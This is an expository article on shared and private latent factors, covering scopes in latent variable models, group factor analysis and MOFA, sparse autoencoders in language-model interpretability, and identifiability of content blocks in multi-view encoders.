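# Shared and Private Latent Factors in Learned Representations

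## What does it mean for a latent factor to be shared or private?

A latent variable model is a statistical model that explains observed variables, which people can measure, in terms of latent variables (or latents), which they cannot. Psychologists use such models to explain the answers on a questionnaire in terms of a few traits, such as extraversion, and computer scientists use them to explain the words in an archive in terms of a few topics.

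A latent has to account for the association between observed variables, as an example from the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Neil Henry (1968) shows. Of 1,000 people, 500 read journal A, and 52% of those also read journal B. Only 28% of the 500 who do not read A read B, so the two habits are associated. Among the 500 better-educated people, however, 60% read B whether or not they read A, and among the other 500, 20% do, also regardless of whether they read A. Education therefore accounts for the whole association. If education had not been measured, a statistician could still have posited a hidden variable with two levels and the same effect, and that variable would be a latent.

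A latent's scope is the set of observed variables it helps determine. A latent is shared if its scope includes two or more variables, and private if it includes just one. Education is shared because it affects readership of both journals, while a gift subscription to journal A would be private because it would affect readership of A alone.

### The possible scopes

A set of n observed variables has 2^n subsets. All but the empty one are possible scopes, because a latent that determines no variables explains nothing. Three variables therefore have 2^3 − 1 = 7 possible scopes, which can be arranged on three levels, with {1}, {2} and {3} at the bottom, {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} in the middle, and {1,2,3} at the top. A line connects each scope to every scope on the next level up that contains it, so {1} connects to {1,2} and {1,3}, and all three pairs connect to {1,2,3}. The scopes are only partially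 ordered, since some, such as {1,2} and {2,3}, overlap without either containing the other. The number of scopes, 2^n − 1, grows quickly, reaching 1,023 for ten variables and more than a million for twenty.

In condensation, a mathematical theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, each latent is labelled with its scope through the contribution relation. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, compares these labels to tags on the notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook's tags list the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk who receives several questions at once fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The notebook with all the tags corresponds to the "top" latent, and notebooks with one tag correspond to "bottom" latents. A visual scene described by Eisenstat (2026) in *Research directions in condensation* illustrates scopes between these extremes. One latent gives the rough position and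 orientation of a tree, and further latents give the details of its branches. If the observed variables are the colours at many points, the tree latent has a large scope and each branch latent has a smaller one, roughly inside it.

### Three tokens, four bits

A small example makes this precise. A data source flips a fair coin to pick a topic, animals or tools, and then generates three tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word that a language model handles as one unit). Given the topic, each token is chosen independently and with equal probability from two words, cat or dog for animals and hammer or saw for tools. The source can produce "cat dog cat" and "saw saw hammer", but never "cat saw dog".

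Four coin flips generate each triple of tokens (X₁, X₂, X₃). One flip chooses the topic T, and for each token Xᵢ, a flip Bᵢ chooses between the first and second word on the topic's list. T has scope {1,2,3}, and each Bᵢ has scope {i}. No latent has a scope of exactly two tokens.

Information theory measures how much each of these carries. The entropy of a variable, written H and measured in bits, is the average of log₂(1/p) over its values, where p is the probability of each value. For k equally likely values, it is log₂ k. Claude Shannon proved that no code for a variable can have an expected length below its entropy. Good codes come close to that limit by giving common events short descriptions. In Demski's illustration, a birdwatcher whose feeder attracts mostly starlings records the species in the diary only when the visitor is not a starling.

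The topic has two equally likely values, so its entropy is 1 bit. Each token has four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits. Two tokens have eight equally likely combinations (two topics × two words × two words), so H(X₁,X₂) is 3 bits. All three tokens have sixteen, so their joint entropy is 4 bits, one for each coin flip. Adding the three tokens' separate entropies would give 6 bits, which is 2 too many because the sum counts the topic three times.

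Three more definitions follow from these numbers.

- Conditional entropy is the uncertainty left in one variable once another is known: H(X₂ | X₁) = H(X₁,X₂) − H(X₁) = 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Someone who has read "cat" knows that the next word is cat or dog, but not which.
- Mutual information is the overlap between two variables: I(X₁;X₂) = H(X₁) + H(X₂) − H(X₁,X₂) = 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 bit. Here the overlap is exactly the topic.
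- Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if their mutual information falls to zero once the third is known. Given T, each token has 1 bit left and the pair has 2, so I(X₁;X₂ | T) = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The topic does for the tokens what education did for the journals.

Suppose we add a fifth coin to the source that decides whether tokens 1 and 2 both appear in capitals, while token 3 stays in lower case. This coin has scope {1,2} because it affects only those two tokens. It raises the mutual information between tokens 1 and 2 to 2 bits, while the mutual information between tokens 1 and 3 stays at 1 bit.

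The original example is simpler than most real data because any single token reveals the topic completely, so H(T | X₁) = 0. In Demski's example of repeated flips of one coin with an unknown bias, the bias is the top latent because it affects every flip, yet no single flip reveals it. The entropies also don't fully determine which latents to use. Three private latents of 2 bits each, one per token with the topic copied into all of them, would reproduce the data just as well if the latents may depend on one another. Condensation has a score that penalises such copying, and the argument for unique scopes depends on rules of that kind.

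### Columns and rows

A table of 1,000 triples drawn from the three-token source has one row per triple and one column per token. A latent's scope is a set of columns, and its support is the set of rows on which it is active, meaning nonzero. Everyday talk of "general" and "specific" factors conflates scope with support, since a factor can be general because it involves many variables or because it is active in many items.

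Some models represent both sets explicitly. Bunte, Leppäaho and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse group factor analysis for biclustering of multiple data sources*, write a data table Y as a sum of terms, one for each factor k:

Y = x₁w₁ᵀ + x₂w₂ᵀ + … + noise

Here xₖ has one entry per row and wₖ has one entry per column, and each cell of the table xₖwₖᵀ is its row's entry times its column's entry. Entries in either vector can be exactly zero. The nonzero entries of xₖ are the factor's support, and the nonzero entries of wₖ are its scope. In the main application, the rows are 53 breast cancer cell lines and the columns are measurements grouped into views, such as gene expression, DNA methylation and protein abundance. A factor may belong to any subset of the views, from a single view to all of them. Whether it counts as shared depends on the unit of analysis. For example, a factor whose scope is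 forty genes, all in the expression view, is private to that view but shared among the genes.

An invented table shows how much support and scope can differ. Its rows are four animals and its columns are four measurements. D marks the cells that a "dog" factor affects, and L marks the cells that a "labrador" factor affects.

| | Bark | Skull shape | Coat colour | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First labrador | D | D | L | L |
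| Second labrador | D | D | L | L |
| Poodle | D | D | – | – |
| Cat | – | – | – | – |

The support of "labrador" (two rows) lies inside the support of "dog" (three rows) because every labrador is a dog. Their scopes, {bark, skull shape} and {coat colour, weight}, are disjoint, but they need not be. If being a labrador affected all four measurements, the more specific factor would have the larger scope.

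Nested scopes do not imply nested supports either. In the three-token data, the scope of B₁ lies inside the scope of T. We can call T active when its value is "tools" and B₁ active when its value is "second word on the list". Each is then active on about half the rows and both are active on about a quarter, so neither support contains the other.

What counts as a row is partly a decision. Eisenstat considers an experiment that measures many properties of many subjects, and treats each subject's measurements as separate variables rather than as another draw from a common distribution. Each cell of the table is then an observed variable, and a scope can be a particular set of subjects and properties. Choosing the columns is also a commitment because, as Demski points out, dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame on them. No one can check a claim about scope without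 a list of the observed variables.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers who look for concepts inside a neural network start from a different kind of table. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called an activation. An activation can be treated as a point h in m-dimensional space, where m is often in the thousands. Single coordinates of h are hard to interpret because one coordinate often responds to several apparently unrelated things.

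The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the smallest case, two properties sharing one dimension, in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. One property pushes the value up from zero and the other pushes it down. If both are rare, they seldom occur together, and taking the positive part for one and the negative part for the other recovers both almost perfectly. A purely linear readout leaves at least half of the variance of each unexplained. Cammarata, however, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the classic evidence for superposition was misread, and estimates from preliminary audits of one language model that about 90% of what its neurons respond to amounts to one main job per direction of response. If this holds up, there is much less reason to untangle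 a network before studying it.

A sparse autoencoder is the standard tool for the untangling. It is a small second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions out of a long list, the dictionary. The first half, the encoder, computes one number for each dictionary entry:

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

W and b are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each of these numbers by a learned direction v in the activation space and adds up the results, together with a constant c:

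ĥ = c + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_D v_D

Each pair of a number zⱼ and a direction vⱼ is a feature, and D is the dictionary size. Training adjusts the weights to make a single quantity small over many activations, which *Latent Terms* (2026) gives in its common form:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_D|)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty, with λ setting the penalty's weight relative to the error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the error term rules out sparse labels that fail to preserve the activation, and the penalty rules out codes that use many small numbers on every example. Later designs control sparsity in other ways. For example, TopK keeps only a fixed number of the largest values for each activation.

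*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) infers from accurate reconstruction that the learned features must be present in the activations. This inference is too strong, because reconstruction constrains only the weighted sum of the dictionary's directions. For example, a dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduces the activation (1, 1) exactly at a penalty of 2λ, while one with a single diagonal direction of length 1 does so at a penalty of about 1.41λ. If the two components always occur together, training will favor the diagonal, regardless of how the network uses them. Shi and colleagues therefore call the learned units "latents" and reserve "feature" for what the network represents. The method has to establish whether the two match. Two other ambiguities are harmless. The order of the dictionary is arbitrary, and doubling a direction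 while halving its coefficient doesn't change the sum, so implementations usually fix every direction's length at 1.

The experimenter chooses the dictionary size, which is normally much larger than m. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) trains a separate autoencoder for each size with the other settings fixed. Shi and colleagues list a dictionary with 16 million entries for GPT-4 and one with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million ever become active. Because people chose these sizes, they don't measure how many concepts either model has. As a dictionary grows, narrower features tend to replace broad ones.

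### Do features have scopes?

A feature's support is the set of tokens on which its number z is above zero. Researchers routinely report the size of this set. For instance, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) classes a feature as dense if it is active on more than a tenth of tokens. Suppose the activations of a million tokens are stacked into a table, with one row per token and one column per coordinate. A sparse autoencoder approximates this table by the same kind of sum that Bunte and colleagues use, in which each feature contributes a list of row entries times a list of column entries. Their model encourages zeros in both lists, but the autoencoder's penalty falls only on the row entries z. Nothing pushes the column entries, which make up the feature's direction v, to zero, so a feature's scope typically includes nearly every coordinate.

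Useful scopes need other observed variables, such as layers or whole models. For language, the obvious choice is token positions, but *Latent Terms* notes that these autoencoders train on the activations of individual tokens, so the objective never refers to groups of positions. One could assign scopes after training. In a model that reads from left to right, the activation at the third token can depend on tokens 1, 2 and 3, but using all three as the scope would give every feature at that position the same label. Measuring each feature's mutual information with each token seems to distinguish features better. In the three-token data, this correctly gives a feature for the topic the scope {1,2,3}.

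A feature that fires when the third token is "cat" is also informative about the other two tokens, because "cat" implies that the topic is animals. It has about 0.31 bits of mutual information with each of them, so by this rule its scope is also {1,2,3}, although its support is only half that of an "animals" feature. The feature carries information about both a shared latent and a private one. This leaves open whether such a feature's scope is a property of the network or only a result of the rule used to assign it.

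## How does factor analysis find which groups of variables share a factor?

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many variables with a small number of latent variables, called factors. Psychologists developed it in the early twentieth century to make sense of test scores. The original method treats variables individually. Later versions group the variables into views, such as gene activity and drug response in the same patients, and estimate which views each factor affects.

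The basic model writes a list of measurements x as a weighted sum of K factors:

x = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_K w_K + noise

If x lists a pupil's scores on several tests, zₖ is the pupil's value on factor k, and the vector wₖ contains the factor's loadings, one for each test. A verbal factor might have a loading of 0.8 on vocabulary, 0.5 on reading speed and 0 on mental arithmetic. When the factors are independent and each has variance 1, the covariance between two tests is the product of their loadings on each factor, summed over the factors. The verbal factor therefore adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the covariance between vocabulary and reading speed, and nothing to the covariance of either with arithmetic.

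The noise in each variable must be independent of the noise in the others. As Klami, Virtanen and colleagues (2014) explain in *Group Factor Analysis*, correlated noise would account for some of the relationships that the factors should describe.

### Two views

Canonical correlation analysis, which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, takes two views of the same items and finds a weighted sum of the variables in each view such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums. *Bayesian group factor analysis with structured sparsity* (Zhao, Gao et al., 2014) describes an equivalent latent variable model in which the two views share common factors, and noise may be correlated within a view but not between views. The common factors must therefore account for all correlation between the views, while the model treats structure found in only one view as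 noise.

Inter-battery factor analysis, named after batteries of psychological tests, gives that private structure its own factors:

x₁ = A₁z₀ + B₁z₁ + noise
x₂ = A₂z₀ + B₂z₂ + noise

The shared factors z₀ appear in both equations, and the private factors z₁ and z₂ in one each. Putting all the loadings into one table makes the scopes visible as a pattern of blocks:

| | Shared factors | Private to view 1 | Private to view 2 |
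|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | A₁ | B₁ | 0 |
| View 2 | A₂ | 0 | B₂ |

An analyst could set this pattern in advance by choosing how many factors of each kind to include. Klami, Virtanen and Kaski (2013), in *Bayesian Canonical Correlation Analysis*, instead fit a model that favours loadings with whole blocks of zeros, so fitting the model determines which factors are shared and which are private.

### Three or more views

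The simplest extension to more views keeps the same two kinds of factor, those that affect every view and those that affect only one. The best-known example, *Joint and individual variation explained (JIVE)* by Lock, Hoadley and colleagues (2013), splits each view into a joint part, an individual part and noise. It requires the joint patterns across samples to be orthogonal to the individual ones, which makes the division between the two parts unique.

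One study applied JIVE to 234 brain tumours, with one view for the activity of 23,293 genes and another for 534 microRNAs, short molecules that help regulate genes. Permutation tests selected five joint components, 33 private to gene activity and 13 private to microRNA. The joint part accounted for only 14% of the variation in gene activity, while the private part accounted for 58%. Yet the joint part separated four known tumour subtypes more clearly than the original data did, so the amount of variance a factor explains is a poor guide to its medical interest.

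With two views, JIVE covers all three possible scopes. With three views, it cannot represent a factor that affects exactly two. Klami and colleagues point out that models of this kind must either report such a factor as common to all three views or split it into separate private factors, and both descriptions are wrong. A model could reserve a set of factors for every possible subset of views, but the number of subsets grows so quickly with the number of views that this soon becomes impractical.

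### How a block of loadings shrinks to zero

Group factor analysis avoids listing the subsets. Virtanen, Klami and colleagues (2012) introduced it in *Bayesian Group Factor Analysis*, with the following model for M views:

x_m = W_m z + noise, for m = 1, …, M

The list of factors z is the same for every view, but each view m has its own loading matrix W_m. Column k of that matrix, w_{m,k}, is the block of loadings that connects factor k to view m. If the whole block is zero, factor k does not affect view m.

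The prior, which expresses what the model assumes before it sees the data, gives every loading in the block a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/α_{m,k}. The number α_{m,k} is a precision, the inverse of a variance, and each pair of a view and a factor has its own. A large precision pulls the whole block towards zero, and a small one leaves it almost free. The fitting algorithm estimates the precisions by repeating two steps:

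1. Given the current precisions, it re-estimates the loadings. In the simple case of a single factor with N samples and a noise variance of 1, each loading is its ordinary least-squares estimate times N/(N + α).
2. Given the loadings, it sets α_{m,k} to the number of variables in the view divided by the expected sum of squares of the block's loadings.

With 100 samples, a block whose true loadings are about 1 changes little, because a precision of 1 shrinks the loadings by only 1% and the next estimate of the precision is again about 1. A block with no real connection to the factor still has least-squares loadings of about 0.1 in size by chance. Successive estimates of its precision rise from 1 to about 51, 91 and 125, because each increase shrinks the loadings further, which raises the next estimate. Statisticians call this automatic relevance determination. It also removes surplus factors,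 since a factor that loses all its blocks has no effect, so the analyst can start with more factors than necessary.

### Reading scopes from loading norms

A block's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared loadings, measures how strongly a factor affects a view. The table below gives invented norms for a collection of film clips that has three views with ten variables each.

| Factor | Pictures | Sound | Subtitles | Scope |
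|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-screen talk | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.8 | All three views |
| Explosion | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0.0 | Pictures and sound |
| Narration | 0.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 | Sound and subtitles |
| Daylight | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.6 | Pictures, perhaps subtitles |
| Tape hiss | 0.0 | 3.1 | 0.0 | Sound |

A factor contributes to the covariance between two views only if its blocks for both views are nonzero. On-screen talk and narration must therefore account for all the covariance between sound and subtitles, since explosions contribute nothing to it. JIVE would have to treat explosions and narration as common to all three views or as several private factors. Crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on several layers or models at once, produce similar tables of norms.

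Daylight is a borderline case. Its block for subtitles has a norm of 0.6, which corresponds to a precision of about 10/0.36 ≈ 28. Klami and colleagues counted a block as active if its precision was below 10 in one simulation and below 100 in an analysis of drugs. Daylight is private to pictures under the first threshold but shared under the second. Klami and colleagues report that their main results changed little with the threshold, but whether a weakly shared factor counts as shared can still depend on it.

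### Recovering known scopes

Klami and colleagues tested whether group factor analysis finds the right scopes by generating 100 samples of 30 variables, split equally into three views. They generated the data from seven factors, one for each nonempty subset of the views. They ran each method ten times from random starting points and kept the best fit. Group factor analysis recovered all seven scopes. A model with only fully shared and private factors showed every two-view factor as active in the third view as well, while factor analysis without views gave noisier loadings. The test favoured group factor analysis, because the data came from the kind of model it assumes.

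Independent precisions become a problem as the number of views grows. The model decides separately whether each factor affects each view, even if dozens of views behave alike. Klami and colleagues therefore link the decisions through a low-rank model of the logarithms of the precisions:

log α_{m,k} = u_m · v_k + a_m + b_k

Each view has a short list of R numbers, u_m, and each factor has a matching list, v_k. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The terms a_m and b_k adjust for views and factors whose precisions are generally high or low. Views with similar lists tend to share factors. For 100 views, 18 factors and R = 4, this takes 590 numbers instead of 1,800 independent precisions.

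A simulation with those dimensions had only 30 samples, four types of views, and 18 factors that each affected 50 views. The low-rank model recovered this structure almost exactly. The version without the link, which used independent precisions, found 40 factors and assigned many of them to between 5 and 40 views. It had split real factors into pieces that each covered fewer views, so an analyst would have seen specialised factors that the source did not contain.

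The low-rank prior helps only when the views fall into types. In the three-view simulation, where every subset had its own factor, models with a rank below three missed the structure. Klami and colleagues suggest choosing the rank R by how well the model predicts one view from the others, and found that a wide range of ranks worked on their real data.

### Music and the brain

Klami and colleagues also applied group factor analysis to brain scans of 11 people listening to a piece of music, treating each brain region as a view. They fitted a separate model to each listener, with 240 time points as samples and 676 small patches of brain divided among 81 regions. A factor's scope is a set of regions that vary together over time. They tested the models by predicting the activity of one region from all the others on unseen data. Low-rank models with R between 2 and 10 outperformed the other factor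 models, including the version with independent precisions. With 30 training samples, the low-rank models also beat standard regression methods, but with 120, a regression method called group lasso did about as well.

At R = 2, each region's list u_m is a point on a plane. The points formed three clusters, one matching the occipital lobe at the back of the brain, one matching the temporal and limbic lobes, and one matching the frontal and parietal lobes. The model had no information about where the regions lay, so these clusters must come from the recorded activity. Klami and colleagues present the analysis as a demonstration and say a serious study of connectivity would have to account for the properties of brain scans.

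### Factors with a scope and a support

In the models so far, a factor can be absent from a view but usually has a nonzero value for every sample. The biclustering model of Bunte and colleagues also allows zeros across the samples, which gives each factor a support as well as a scope. Each entry of the factor and loading vectors has an on-off switch. The entry is exactly zero (the spike) if the switch is off, and comes from a normal distribution (the slab) if it is on. This is called a spike-and-slab prior. The switches for one factor's loadings within a view share the same probability of being on, so a gene is more likely to load on a factor if many other genes in its view do.

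Using switches still requires a threshold, because the algorithm draws many plausible solutions and a switch can be on in some and off in others. In the simulations, Bunte and colleagues counted a cell of the table as part of a factor if it was nonzero in more than half of 101 draws.

The method found the correct number of factors in 90.4% of the simulation runs and one too many in another 9%. Knowing which variables belonged to which view gave it an advantage over a sparse factor analysis of the combined table only when the views differed in their signal or noise levels.

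Bunte and colleagues also tried it on a public challenge to predict how strongly 18 breast cancer cell lines would respond to 31 drugs, given the responses of 35 other lines. It scored 0.592, compared with 0.583 for the winning entry, although they ran it after the challenge had ended. The first factor distinguished two known cancer types, basal and luminal, without using the labels. But these factors capture only a small part of the drug response. Of the three Bunte and colleagues examined most closely, the strongest predicted 1.26% of the variance in the test data.

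### MOFA and later methods

Biologists often use MOFA, a descendant of group factor analysis. In *Multi‐Omics Factor Analysis*, Argelaguet, Velten and colleagues (2018) combine a separate precision for each factor in each view with spike-and-slab switches on individual loadings. They also add a faster fitting algorithm and noise models for count and binary data. On data from 200 patients with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, MOFA took 25 minutes, while an implementation of group factor analysis took 34 hours.

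The leukaemia data had four views: mutations, gene activity, DNA methylation (chemical marks on DNA) and cells' response to drugs. MOFA kept ten factors. The first two affected most views and matched two established clinical markers. Another affected only gene activity and drug response, and Argelaguet and colleagues linked it to oxidative stress, which had received little attention in this disease.

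MOFA measures a factor's strength in each view by the share of that view's variance it explains, so sharing is a matter of degree. The user sets a minimum, 2% in this study, and the algorithm drops any factor that falls below it in every view. In a second study, of mouse stem cells, one factor explained between 53% and 72% of the variance in the methylation views but only 7% in gene activity. Argelaguet and colleagues call this factor shared, and it does track a known change in the cells, but with a 10% cut-off it would have counted as specific to methylation.

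*Simultaneous Representation Learning of Multi‐Omics and Clinical Outcome Data* (2026) uses the same classification of factors, sorting them into those common to all views, those common to some and those unique to one, and adds clinical outcomes such as cognitive scores to the fit. Other methods divide the rows of the table to compare groups of samples. *MOFA+* (Argelaguet, Arnol and colleagues, 2020) extends MOFA to several groups of samples as well as several views. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Multi‐Study Factor Analysis* (2026) covers models for multiple studies, including Tetris, in which any subset of the studies can share a factor. According to the tutorial, applied researchers often cannot tell which of these models to choose.

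### How far the data fix the scopes

Factor analysis has an ambiguity called rotation, in which mixtures of the original factors reproduce the same covariances. Rotation can change which views a factor affects. Suppose views A and B contain one variable each. A shared factor has a loading of 1 on both variables, and a factor private to A has a loading of 1. Ignoring noise, the variances are 2 for A and 1 for B, and the covariance is 1. A shared factor with loadings of √2 on A and 1/√2 on B, together with a factor private to B with a loading of 1/√2, gives the same variances and covariance. If the factors are normally distributed, even unlimited data cannot determine whether the private factor belongs to A or B.

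Having more variables in each view usually resolves the ambiguity in this example. If the private factor has a different pattern of loadings on the variables in A than the shared factor, no rotation can move the private factor to B. Two factors with the same scope are harder to separate, because mixing them leaves every zero block in place. *Statistical analysis of block structured latent variable models* (2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for identifying the factors when the block pattern and the orthogonality constraints are known. The condition fails if two factors have identical block memberships. It may therefore be possible to tell that two factors link sound and subtitles, but not what each one represents.

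In practice the scopes are unknown too. Leppäaho, Ammad-ud-din and Kaski (2016), in *GFA*, describe the factorisation as unidentifiable, with very many separate solutions that fit well. They know of no sampling method that explores all of these solutions in high-dimensional data, so their software looks for factors that recur across runs. Bunte and colleagues did the same with 50 runs on the breast cancer data. They treated two factors as the same if their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns, exceeded 0.80. An average run had about 53 factors, of which only 25 matched factors found in at least half of the runs. *Novel Musculoskeletal Hypotheses in the Armed Services Trauma and Rehabilitation Outcome (ADVANCE)* (2026) uses the same threshold in a sparse group factor analysis of a military trauma cohort, with five sampling chains.

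A factor that recurs across runs may still change when the analyst changes the views. *Genotype-Associated Molecular Phenotypes Across Brain and Gut Compartments in Male 5xFAD Mice* (2026) fits a multi-view factor model to six brain and gut views of 18 mice, some of them with mutations that cause a condition like Alzheimer's disease. One factor was associated with the mutations. Its correlation with the matching factor was at least 0.99 in four of five reruns, but 0.67 in the fifth. When any one view was left out, the model still found a factor associated with the mutations, but its correlation with the original ranged from 0.58 to 0.97. The association disappeared in a model of the gut views alone. The mice seem to differ in a way that affects several measurements, but the composition of the factor depends partly on which measurements the analyst included.

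The analyst must also decide in advance how to group the variables. Klami and colleagues divided gene activity in three cancer cell lines into 139 biological pathways per line, so a factor could count as shared even if it affected pathways in only one cell line.

Some methods divide the task into stages. *Inference on covariance structure in high-dimensional multi-view data* (2025) estimates the factors active in each view and relies on a separate method, such as a version of JIVE, to determine which are shared. *Testing and segmentation of joint and individual components* (2026) tests for components common to all views, removes them, and then repeats this for smaller subsets, down to pairs. Its results depend on the order of the subsets, because removing a component from one subset changes what is left for the next. Group factor analysis avoids this dependence by fitting all factors together,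 but its random starting points can lead to different solutions.

All of these methods also model only linear relationships. Argelaguet and colleagues acknowledge that MOFA can miss strongly nonlinear ones. For example, suppose a latent z is normally distributed with mean 0, and one view records z while another records z². The first view completely determines the second, yet their covariance is zero because positive and negative values of z cancel out. A linear factor model would describe this single shared latent as two private factors. Recovering it requires a nonlinear map from the latents to the views, such as a neural network.

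## Can neural encoders recover shared and private factors from several views?

A neural encoder is a network that turns an observation, such as an image or a sentence, into a short list of numbers. Encoders can find shared latents that linear factor analysis misses. For example, if one view records z and the other records z², one encoder can square the first view while the other copies the second, and their outputs will agree on every item. The views share the size of z, and its sign is private to the first view. But functions this flexible can also produce many latents that played no part in generating the data, so theorists have looked for conditions under which training must recover the ones that did.

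### Why one view is not enough

Suppose two independent latents, z₁ and z₂, each with a standard normal distribution, generate an image through an unknown smooth and invertible function. Rotating each point (z₁, z₂) in the plane around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin leaves the distribution unchanged, because the rotation preserves area and the density is the same in every direction. The new coordinates are therefore also independent and normal, and a different function generates exactly the same images from them. Yet each new coordinate mixes both old ones, so the original pair cannot be identified from the images, however many there are.

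Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that this identifiability problem is general. According to *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026), identifiability under nonlinear mixing requires extra structure.

A second view of the same item is one source of structure. Suppose a photograph depends on an object's shape and the lighting, while its caption depends on the shape and the writer's choice of words. We train an encoder for each view and require their outputs to match on every item. If the photograph encoder responded to the lighting, changing the lighting would change its output but not the caption encoder's, and the two would stop matching. The outputs can therefore depend only on the shape.

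### Content, style and the training objective

Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, turn this argument into a theorem for any number of views. View k depends on its own subset Sₖ of the latents:

xₖ = fₖ(the latents in Sₖ)

Each function fₖ is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so a view fully determines its own latents. The latents may influence one another, but their joint density must be smooth and positive almost everywhere. Yao and colleagues give the example of a patient with an X-ray, an MRI scan and a blood test, each of which reflects only part of the patient's condition.

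The content of a set of views is the intersection of their subsets Sₖ, or equivalently every latent whose scope includes the whole set. A view's other latents are its style relative to that set. Style latents are not always private. For example, a latent that affects views 1, 2 and 3 is content for views 1 and 2, but becomes style when view 4 is added to the set.

If the content has d latents, each encoder gₖ outputs d numbers between 0 and 1. Training minimises

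L = Σ E‖gⱼ(xⱼ) − gₖ(xₖ)‖ − Σ H(gₖ(xₖ))

The first sum adds up the average distance between the outputs of each pair of views for the same item. On its own it would be useless, because encoders that always output 0.5 agree perfectly. The second sum adds up the entropies of the outputs, using the version of entropy for continuous variables. For numbers between 0 and 1, this entropy is at most 0, and it equals 0 only if the numbers are spread uniformly. L therefore cannot fall below 0.

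The theorem states that encoders that minimise L block-identify the content. This means that their output equals h(c), where c is the content and h is some smooth, invertible function, so the output contains all the information about the content and no other information. The proof has three steps:

1. Encoders with L = 0 exist. They can invert fₖ, keep only the content, and rescale it to a uniform distribution.
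2. At L = 0 the outputs match exactly, so they cannot depend on style, for the same reason that the photograph's encoder cannot respond to lighting.
3. A smooth map from the content to a uniform distribution of the same dimension must be invertible under the theorem's assumptions, so the outputs lose none of the content.

Block-identifiability does not guarantee that the encoders recover each latent individually. If the content is an object's horizontal and vertical position in a picture, the encoders may instead return its distance and direction from a corner.

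### One encoder per view

This theorem requires new encoders for every set of views. Four views form 11 sets of two or more, which would take 28 encoders. A second theorem needs only four encoders, one per view, each with an output for every latent in Sₖ. For every set of views, a selector, a list of zeros and ones, marks the outputs that have to match. The theorem applies to the solution whose selectors mark the most outputs among those that minimise the loss. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know the size of each content block, but must still know the number of latents in each view.

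The entropy term also has to change, because it pushes the outputs toward a uniform distribution, which would make them independent of one another. The true latents may be dependent, so Yao and colleagues apply the term to a transformed copy of the outputs. The outputs themselves can then be dependent.

In principle, the selectors identify each latent's scope. But Yao and colleagues acknowledge that optimising them this way is impractical, and suggest treating the content block sizes as settings to tune.

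### Four views and six latents

The main example in the paper has the following pattern, where a dot marks a latent that affects a view.

| | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | z₄ | z₅ | z₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | • | • | • | • | • | |
| View 2 | • | • | • | | • | • |
| View 3 | • | • | • | • | | • |
| View 4 | • | • | | • | • | • |

The content of views 1 and 2 is {z₁, z₂, z₃, z₅}, and the content of views 1 and 3 is {z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄}. Once the encoders have identified such blocks, three rules show which other blocks can follow from them:

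- **Intersection.** The latents common to two blocks are always identifiable as a block. The proof treats the two blocks as new views and applies the first theorem again. Here this gives {z₁, z₂, z₃}.
- **Complement.** The rest of a block is identifiable if it is independent of the part the two blocks have in common. Removing {z₁, z₂}, the content of all four views, from {z₁, z₂, z₃} isolates z₃.
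- **Union.** Two blocks can be joined if their common part and the two remainders are mutually independent. Joining {z₁, z₂, z₃} and {z₁, z₂, z₄} gives {z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄}.

If the latents are independent, these rules isolate z₃, z₄, z₅ and z₆, because each is missing from a different view. They cannot separate z₁ from z₂, because both affect all four views and every block that contains one also contains the other. Linear factor models have the same difficulty with factors that affect identical groups of variables.

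### How well the encoders did

Yao and colleagues simulated this example with normally distributed latents and random invertible networks as the functions fₖ. They tried to predict each true latent from the encoders' outputs and reported R², the share of the latent's variance that the prediction explains. With independent latents, R² was close to 1 for content and close to 0 for style.

Correlated latents make the scores harder to interpret. The content shared by all four views is {z₁, z₂}, but the true values of these two latents predict z₃, z₄, z₅ and z₆ with R² of 0.32, 0.65, 0.58 and 0.71. Predictions from the encoders' outputs scored about the same, so a style latent can be predictable even if the encoders have captured only content.

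The results on images were weaker. In one test, three rendered images of an object shared some properties and differed in others. The encoders identified the object's class perfectly. In one setting, the images differed in the positions of the object and the spotlight but were meant to share the hues of the object and the background. R² was 0.92 for the background's hue but only 0.32 for the object's. Yao and colleagues blame the finite dataset, in which they could find only approximate matches for the shared properties.

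They also compared their method with Ada-GVAE, an earlier autoencoder, on pairs of images, using a disentanglement score that reaches 1 when each output captures a single factor. Their method scored 0.42 against Ada-GVAE's 0.11 on one dataset and 0.30 against 0.09 on another. This is a clear improvement, but far from a full separation of the factors.

A multimodal experiment used two images and a caption. All three shared only the object's shape. The two images also shared the background colour, and the first image and the caption also shared the object's position. A single training run matched the results of two earlier methods that each handle only one kind of pair. The main version supplied the true content indices, so it tested whether encoders can learn blocks with known scopes, not whether they can discover the scopes.

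In another test with three views, the second image differed from the first in its hues and rotation. The outputs predicted the object's position in the image with a score of 1.00 and its class with 0.82. They predicted the caption's phrasing, which is private to the text, with a score of only 0.21.

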